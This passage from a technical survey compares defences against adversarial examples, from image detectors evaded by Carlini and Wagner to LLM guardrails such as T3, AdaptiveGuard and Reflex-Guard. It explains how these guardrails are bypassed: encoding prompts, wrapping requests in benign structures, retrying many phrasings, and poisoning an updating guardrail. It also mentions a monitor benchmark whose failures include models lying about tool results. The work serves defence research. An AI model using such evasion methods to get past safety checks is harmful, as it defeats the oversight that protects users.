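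On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this system and the earlier single-layer version outperformed the undefended network under attack. Using three layers instead of one improved results only slightly. Rejection rates rose at first as the attacker made larger changes, then fell once the altered images became indistinguishable from the training data in the layers the system examined. Some of the apparent robustness to small changes comes from the scoring, which counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error but rejecting an altered one, however slight the change, as a success. If the system rejects 10% of unaltered images, its measured accuracy can jump by up to ten percentage points as soon as the attacker is allowed any change at all.

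The attack was adaptive, but it may not have been the strongest available. It minimised the true class's score minus the highest rival score, without accounting for the reject option. Suppose θ is 0 and the attacker can reach two altered images. In the first, the true class scores −1.5 and the best rival −0.2, a difference of −1.3, but the system rejects the image because neither score exceeds θ. In the second, the scores are −0.6 and 0.3, a difference of −0.9, and the system accepts the image under the wrong label. Minimising the difference selects the first image, so the attack fails. An attacker who also required the rival's score to exceed θ would choose the second.

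Some defences estimate the density of the training data instead of using an SVM. Feinman and colleagues' detector applies a kernel density estimate to a network's last hidden layer and flags images in sparse regions. *FADER* (2020) treats this detector and the single-layer SVM as versions of one design, since both measure how close an image is to the training data in the network's last hidden layer. Both therefore have the weakness that Melis and colleagues found.

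### Closed in the features but open in the pixels

Suppose a classifier accepts an image as "cup" when the features a network computes from it fall in a closed region A of feature space. The attacker chooses the image, so they can use any image whose features fall in A to get the label "cup". The set of such images can stretch across all of pixel space even if A is tiny.

An image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, can be plotted as a point in a square. If a network computes only the sum of the pixels and the classifier accepts sums from 0.9 to 1.1, the accepted interval is narrow and closed, but the accepted images form a stripe from one corner of the square to the opposite one. An image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel has the same sum as its mirror image, so the classifier gives both the same result.

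The iCub system reduces 49,152 pixel values to 4,096 features, so around any image there are at least 45,056 independent directions in which a very small change has essentially no effect on the features. This insensitivity becomes a weakness when images that people see as different objects have the same features. On its own, it need not help an attacker, because a good network should ignore differences in lighting or background.

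The features are also very sensitive to certain small changes. Melis and colleagues altered images by a distance of 10 in pixel space and measured how far the features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average and adversarial changes by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. A change that people barely notice can therefore move an image far enough in feature space to enter the region of another class.

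As the enclosure claim predicts, the attacker imitates the other class, but only in the features. Biggio and Roli point out that the altered images' features become indistinguishable from those of the target class, while the images themselves still look nothing like it. Adding metadata to a PDF had a similar effect on PDFrate, although PDFrate's designers chose its features, whereas the image network learned its own.

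A designer can limit the sensitivity by training the network so that small changes to the pixels cause only small changes to the features. If a pixel change of length d can move the features by at most Kd, an image whose features lie a distance m outside A needs a change of at least m/K to enter A. K has to hold for the worst direction of pixel change, so tests with random noise would make the network look far safer than it is. Limiting K doesn't stop two very different images from having the same features.

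### Comparing images with generated ones

Schott and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring closeness in the pixels. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the most similar image that each model can produce. Each search tries 8,000 random starting points and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. The method then chooses a digit based mainly on how close each generated image is to the original, with a penalty if producing it took an unusual setting of the model.

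If we ignore that penalty, the distances give a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. Let d₃ be the distance from an image of a 3 to the closest generated 3, and d₇ the distance to the closest generated 7. A change of length ε can raise d₃ by at most ε and lower d₇ by at most ε, so the image can't be classified as a 7 until ε reaches (d₇ − d₃)/2. If d₃ is 2 and d₇ is 6, the attacker needs a change of at least 2. To be classified as a 7, the altered image must be at least as close to some generated 7 as to any generated 3, and people can see that closeness because it is measured in pixels.

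Schott and colleagues attacked the model with many methods, including one designed for it that moves the image towards the best generated image of another digit. The table gives the results for the strongest combination of attacks on each model. The binary version first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median Euclidean change needed | Accuracy, Euclidean change up to 1.5 | Accuracy, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Median number of pixels changed |
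|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | 0% | 9 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 35% | 88% | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 53% | 22% | 10 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | 8% | 22 |
| Binary version | 99.0% | 1.3 | 39% | 77% | 36 |

Analysis by synthesis was the most robust model when the attacker's changes were limited by Euclidean distance. It did poorly when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, but that limit allows a Euclidean change of up to 8.4. The adversarially trained network did best in that test, which used the kind and size of attack it had been trained on. However, it was easier to fool than an ordinary network when the attacker changed only a few pixels.

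The altered digits mostly looked like something between the original and the digit the model assigned. The enclosure claim predicts this resemblance, but enclosure may not be the cause. The model doesn't close its regions, because it has no reject option and labels even noise as a digit, although its confidence falls towards 10% for each digit when none of its digit models fits. The resemblance follows from comparing pixels with generated digits. Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which don't close their regions either, also produced some images that blended two digits.

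The robustness figures could be too high because Schott and colleagues could not calculate the model's exact gradient, so they had to estimate it or use attacks that don't need one. They also derived a guarantee for each image, using a calculation like the one above. These guarantees average 0.69, and the true median probably lies between about 0.69 and 2.3. The guarantee assumes that the search always finds the best generated image, which they consider nearly true in practice.

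The bigger limitation is that the method didn't work well on photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly, compared with over 90% for ordinary networks. It is much easier to build a model that generates plausible digits than one that covers the full range of plausible dog pictures.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) proposes a related method, the deep Bayes classifier. To make it more robust on CIFAR-10, the paper combines the generative model with features from an ordinary image network. This brings back the risk that a learned representation gives different images the same features. The paper reports that the classifier was more robust than ordinary networks and that its detection methods worked against many attacks.

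*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later tested the classifier along with other defences, and notes that its complexity makes it particularly hard to evaluate. The classifier scores how well its models reconstruct the image, then rejects images with unusual class probabilities. According to Pintor and colleagues, the re-evaluation found overstated robustness claims for 13 defences, even though guidelines for testing defences properly were already available.

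### Detectors that the attacker knows about

Other researchers did not change the classifier but added a separate detector for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, including Feinman's density estimate, and evaded them all. Five made adaptive attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data sets. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the detectors looked identical to the originals.

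Carlini and Wagner's attack on a detector by Grosse and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The detector is a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, which it learns from simulated attacks. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network with the extra class included, and succeeded every time. The average change they had to make to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

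Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network, so an attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function by adding an extra class with the score (D + 1) × Z, where Z is the classifier's highest class score and D is the detector's score, which is positive for suspected attacks. As long as Z is positive, the extra class has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that gives the highest score to a wrong class other than the extra one therefore evades both networks. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31.

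Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious form of the function often made a detector look much more secure than it was, because the attacker's search worked badly. Pintor and colleagues suggest that if an altered image fools the classifier on its own but not the classifier with its detector, the attack may not have accounted for the detector properly.

The detectors by Grosse and by Gong learn to recognize known attacks, so they don't enclose the real images, and their failure is weak evidence about whether enclosure works. Feinman's detector is a better test because it flags images whose features lie in sparse regions. It also failed, as did most of the one-class image detectors from 2025 described earlier.

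In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) defend anomaly detection. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about a detector deployed with it. They also point out that a stronger attack can be easier to detect, so attackers can't simply make larger changes until they succeed.

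On MNIST, the detectors caught 98.5% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know a detector existed. Keeping only the detector's details secret helps much less. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detectors by training their own copies on different data and attacking those. On CIFAR-10, detection worked badly even when the attacker was unaware of it, since catching 70% of the adversarial examples meant flagging 40% of the real images.

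### How much a reject option can add

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a defense that rejects adversarial examples up to a given attack size can be turned into one that correctly classifies them up to half that size. Many researchers had assumed that rejecting adversarial examples was much easier than classifying them correctly.

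Suppose a classifier with a reject option is robust on an image x up to a distance ε. That means it labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr uses it to build a second classifier, which never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image z, the second classifier works as follows:

1. If the first classifier gives z a label, use that label.
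2. If it rejects z, search for any image within ε/2 of z that it doesn't reject, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. The search will succeed because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the first classifier accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is also within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. The first classifier rejects or correctly labels every image that close to x, and it didn't reject this one, so the label must be correct.

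The one-feature example from the theory section shows the same effect, except that the classifier flags inputs as malicious instead of rejecting them. The histogram accepts only the range of the legitimate inputs, 0 to 0.25, so an evader starting from 0.5 has to move an input by at least 0.25. If the classifier also accepts any input within 0.125 of that range, the legitimate region grows to −0.125 to 0.375, which is the looser closed boundary from the same example. Inputs of either class can then change by almost 0.125 without being misclassified. The tight boundary was twice as resistant to evasion only because it left no margin for legitimate inputs.

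The search is trivial in one dimension, but in an image with thousands of pixels, finding an image that the first classifier accepts can take an impractical amount of computation, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that the proof is still informative because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on attacked versions of images outside the training set. The second classifier needs no more training data than the first. If a new detector implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or its evaluation missed a stronger attack.

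Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best available at the time. The table shows four of the 12. For detectors whose designers reported only separate error rates, Tramèr added up the rates of false positives, missed attacks and classifier errors, and subtracted the total from 100%. This tends to understate what the designers claimed.

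| Defence | Data | Attack size | Claimed robust accuracy | Best known classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| Density estimate (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Deep Bayes classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |
| Detector by Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |

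An adaptive attack isn't always enough to test a detector properly. Raghuram's detector was tested with one, and its designers reported good detection on MNIST against changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace the image with a real one of another class, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

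Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably robust on 39% of images when each pixel could change by up to 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at twice that change, 8/255. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it.

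The theorem limits how much enclosure can improve robustness to changes in real images from the classes the network was trained on. It measures robustness only around those images, so it doesn't cover noise or objects of an unknown class. A reject option can still be very useful for such inputs, as it was for the new malicious input at −0.5 in the one-feature example.

The proof also needs a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. An attacker who can only add keywords to a PDF does not meet these conditions, because the search would have to remove keywords to get back to the original file. Rejecting unusual files could therefore give more than a factor of two against such an attacker, provided the detector reads the features correctly and the attacker cannot remove anything.

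## Language-model guardrails trained on acceptable prompts

Most guardrails are two-class classifiers trained on acceptable and harmful prompts, so they can have blind spots like those of a malware detector. Many of the prompts they must catch are jailbreaks, which are written to make a chatbot do something its developers tried to prevent. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and on the same prompts disguised in three ways. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% under the three disguises.

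*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a language model processes. Its detector caught every attack of the two types it had trained on, but only 18.2% of attacks of a type left out of training. Another detector caught all 300 attacks of that type, so they weren't inherently hard to recognise.

An enclosing guardrail would instead learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag everything else. Acceptable prompts are the legitimate class here.

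### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, built a guardrail of this kind, called T3. Its training data contain no harmful prompts. For most tests, they used about 40,000 acceptable prompts from public collections of instructions and questions. T3 works as follows:

1. Three language models each turn a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
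2. T3 draws a ball around every prompt in its reference set of acceptable prompts, reaching as far as that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the set. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts.
3. It calculates four statistics for the new prompt: whether it lies in any reference ball (precision), how many reference balls contain it (density), what share of the reference prompts lie in its own ball (recall), and whether any of them do (coverage).
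4. Three embeddings with four statistics each give 12 numbers. T3 fits a one-class SVM, or a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, to the values that acceptable prompts produce.
5. It flags a new prompt if its 12 numbers are more unusual than a chosen threshold allows.

T3 therefore encloses the typical values of the statistics directly and the embeddings only indirectly. A prompt far from all the reference prompts lies outside every reference ball, which is rare for an acceptable prompt. The balls are larger where reference prompts are sparse, so the boundary is looser there.

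### Results on 18 benchmarks

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks covering toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, harmful prompts in several languages, and over-refusal (the blocking of harmless prompts that sound dangerous). Their main measure is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful prompts. They report rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. The table compares the one-class SVM version of T3 with PolyGuard, a guardrail trained on harmful examples, on seven of the benchmarks.

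| Benchmark | Harmful inputs | T3, false positives | PolyGuard, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 2% | 53% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic online comments | 17% | 54% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak test prompts | 45% | 72% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful instructions | 68% | 78% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 88% | 73% |
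| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts, compared with safe ones that sound dangerous | 25% | 53% |

T3's best results depend partly on which guardrail it is compared with. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in false positives on OffensEval relative to DuoGuard, which flagged 75% of acceptable prompts. PolyGuard and Google's Perspective API flagged 53% and 52%, so the reduction relative to them is about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective's false positive rate was 14%, slightly lower than T3's.

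A bigger problem is that the acceptable prompts in most of these tests came from collections of instructions, while many of the harmful ones were social media posts or comments. A classifier that could only tell a tweet from an instruction would do well on OffensEval, which included no harmless tweets to expose this. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, and T3 trained on 3,500 of the safe ones. The two versions of T3 flagged 22% and 25% of OR-Bench's safe prompts, while Llama Guard flagged 15%.

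T3 also benefits from seeing many similar harmful prompts at once, because recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts. Suppose a harmful prompt is 0.5 away from the nearest reference prompt. Among thousands of similar harmful prompts, its ball might have a radius of only 0.3 and contain no reference prompts, which makes the prompt look unusual. If it is the only harmful prompt among ordinary ones, the nearest new prompts are probably at least 0.5 away, so its ball is likely to contain reference prompts.

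This could explain much of T3's advantage. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the false positive rate on four benchmarks rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35%. T3 would not benefit in the same way when someone sends a single harmful prompt.

The false positive rates were also measured at a different threshold for each benchmark, whereas a company using T3 would have to choose a single threshold without knowing which attacks to expect. Even a 2% rate can mean that most alarms are false when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail catches 95% of them, a million prompts produce 950 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones.

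### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar failures

Ganguly and colleagues also report that a single version of T3, trained on English text, works in more than 14 languages. On one benchmark covering 14 languages, the one-class SVM version had an AUROC of about 98% in every language (guessing would give 50%). But the acceptable prompts came from the same collection for every language, so the test couldn't show whether T3 also flags harmless prompts because of their language.

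In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced MOOD, a benchmark that tests monitors on kinds of failure missing from their training data. They trained a two-class guard on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure, such as jailbreaks, insecure code and lying about whether a software tool had worked. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard caught 91% of familiar unsafe ones but an average of only 38.8% across the seven unfamiliar kinds.

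Feng and colleagues then added two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard's score, much as a 1.5C classifier combines one-class and two-class scores. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal features are from the average of the safe ones, scaled by the safe ones' spread in each direction. A limit on this distance encloses the safe conversations in an ellipsoid.

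Together, the two measures raised average detection to 45.7%. Jailbreak detection rose from 46% to 70%, but insecure-code detection rose only from 0% to 0.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that many unfamiliar failures looked familiar because a model's internal features can lose distinctions that didn't matter during training. Closed regions in image networks had the same weakness.

They also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the data that define the ellipsoid lowered the rate to 7.6% without reducing average detection of the unfamiliar failures.

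A developer can therefore greatly reduce a known type of false alarm with very little data. It is harder to find all the unusual but harmless things people ask a general chatbot, and to check them before adding them to the training data. T3 may work better on Swahili because it uses multilingual embeddings, but confirming this would require testing it on harmless Swahili prompts.

### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

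Yang and colleagues use unfamiliarity mainly as a signal to retrain. AdaptiveGuard is a small language model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. During training, it also computes an energy score for each prompt from z₁ and z₂, the model's raw scores for the two labels:

s(x) = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

T is a constant that controls how smoothly the formula combines the two scores. The energy is low when at least one label has a high score. Training pushes the energy below one limit for ordinary prompts and above another for about 17,000 jailbreak prompts. This helps the model learn features that separate the two groups, but AdaptiveGuard therefore needs examples of attacks, unlike T3.

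Once in use, AdaptiveGuard detects unfamiliar prompts by Mahalanobis distance rather than the energy score, which worked less well in the tests. It measures a new prompt's distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and classifies the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold. This puts a separate closed boundary around each class.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some of them harmful. The detector flagged about 95% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. Its precision was 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts. They then updated the model on one detected jailbreak at a time. It reached its best detection rate on a new type after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

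The updates used only real jailbreaks, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the model learns from false alarms. If nobody checks the flagged prompts, the model could learn to block harmless ones. An attacker could cause this by sending strange but harmless prompts, which would be a form of poisoning.

The method also depends on attacks looking unusual. A jailbreak that resembles an ordinary acceptable prompt triggers no update, which is the recovery problem that Sethi and colleagues described. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that instead adds the attacks it missed to a store of known examples. Its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. This guardrail can learn from ordinary-looking attacks, but only after someone discovers that it missed them.

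### When the embedding hides the attack

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast two-class guardrail that classifies prompts by their embeddings. The guardrail was trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts. Its best version caught 95.9% of harmful prompts on the paper's main test.

When Ahmed and colleagues encoded 100 harmful prompts as strings of letters and digits, the guardrail detected only 7%. Adding a preprocessing step that decodes such strings raised this to 100%. Without the decoding, an enclosing boundary might not have helped, because they found that the encoded prompts looked similar to benign ones in the embedding space. As with PDF detectors, the feature extractor has to interpret the input the same way as the software that the attack targets.

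The guardrail also missed all 60 prompts that placed a harmful request inside a benign-looking structure. Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60. Ahmed and colleagues report that none of 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.03, but this is hard to reconcile with their main results, which imply that about 5% of benign prompts scored above even 0.25. The lower threshold probably causes more false alarms than they report.

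### Testing against an attacker who adapts

None of the tests of T3 used an attacker who optimised prompts against it. The closest test used 46 harmful requests that another research team had rewritten to resemble study questions. T3 could catch 95% of them with a false positive rate of 4%, but that team designed the rewriting to get past chatbots, not T3, and nobody revised the prompts after T3 flagged them. The tests of AdaptiveGuard and Reflex-Guard also used fixed sets of attacks, and MOOD measures how well monitors recognise unfamiliar failures, not whether someone can evade them.

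A fixed benchmark measures how much of a known collection of prompts a guardrail covers. It helps find gaps, and a low score is enough to show that a guardrail is weak. A high score is much weaker evidence that the guardrail resists evasion, because an attacker can try again. If a guardrail misses 5% of the ways to phrase a request, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 50 phrasings has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

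AUROC has the same limitation. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains that it measures how well a detector ranks two fixed collections of prompts, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until its score falls below the threshold. Adaptive attacks nearly always evaded the detector that the paper proposes, and they have bypassed many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

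### Harmful requests in ordinary language

Ganguly and colleagues assume that for language models, too, making an attack resemble acceptable inputs makes it less effective. They argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This describes attacks that use strange strings of characters or elaborate disguises. But chatbots respond to ordinary language, so a harmful request can use the same vocabulary and sentence structure as an acceptable one.

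T3's results suggest that this conflict is weak for plainly worded requests. On five of the six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests, both versions of T3 had false positive rates between 45% and 88%. When Ganguly and colleagues applied a simpler enclosure, Mahalanobis distance, directly to the embeddings, it did even worse, with an AUROC below 50% on five of the six and only 22% on MaliciousInstruct. The harmful instructions in MaliciousInstruct usually looked more typical than the acceptable prompts, so a tighter boundary would have flagged mostly acceptable ones.

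Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred chatbot answers from rejected ones that sometimes differed by a single word. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of toxic language in the preferred answers, and suggest combining T3 with a system that reasons about a prompt's intent.

The 46 requests rewritten as study questions are some evidence in the other direction, because T3 rated them unusual despite their innocent wording. However, the acceptable prompts in that test were general instructions, and one method had produced all 46 requests, so T3 may have detected their shared style. Comparing them with real students' questions would show whether T3 can detect the harmful intent.

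An attacker can change a prompt's wording freely but has to keep enough of its meaning to get a useful answer. Meaning is therefore the closest equivalent to a conserved feature in malware, but a guardrail can rely on it only if the embedding captures it and few legitimate users ask for similar things. Students, doctors and security researchers all ask about dangerous subjects, so a general chatbot that refused everything close to a harmful request would turn many of them away.

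Enclosing the acceptable prompts is more useful for a chatbot with a narrow purpose. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the acceptable inputs were mathematics problems and the others were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking, nearly every method separated them almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues developed AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll road operator whose assistant answers customers' questions about invoices and payments. An enclosing guardrail could block unrelated requests to that assistant with few false alarms. It would be less useful against a customer who asks how to drive through a toll point without paying, because that question is also about tolls.
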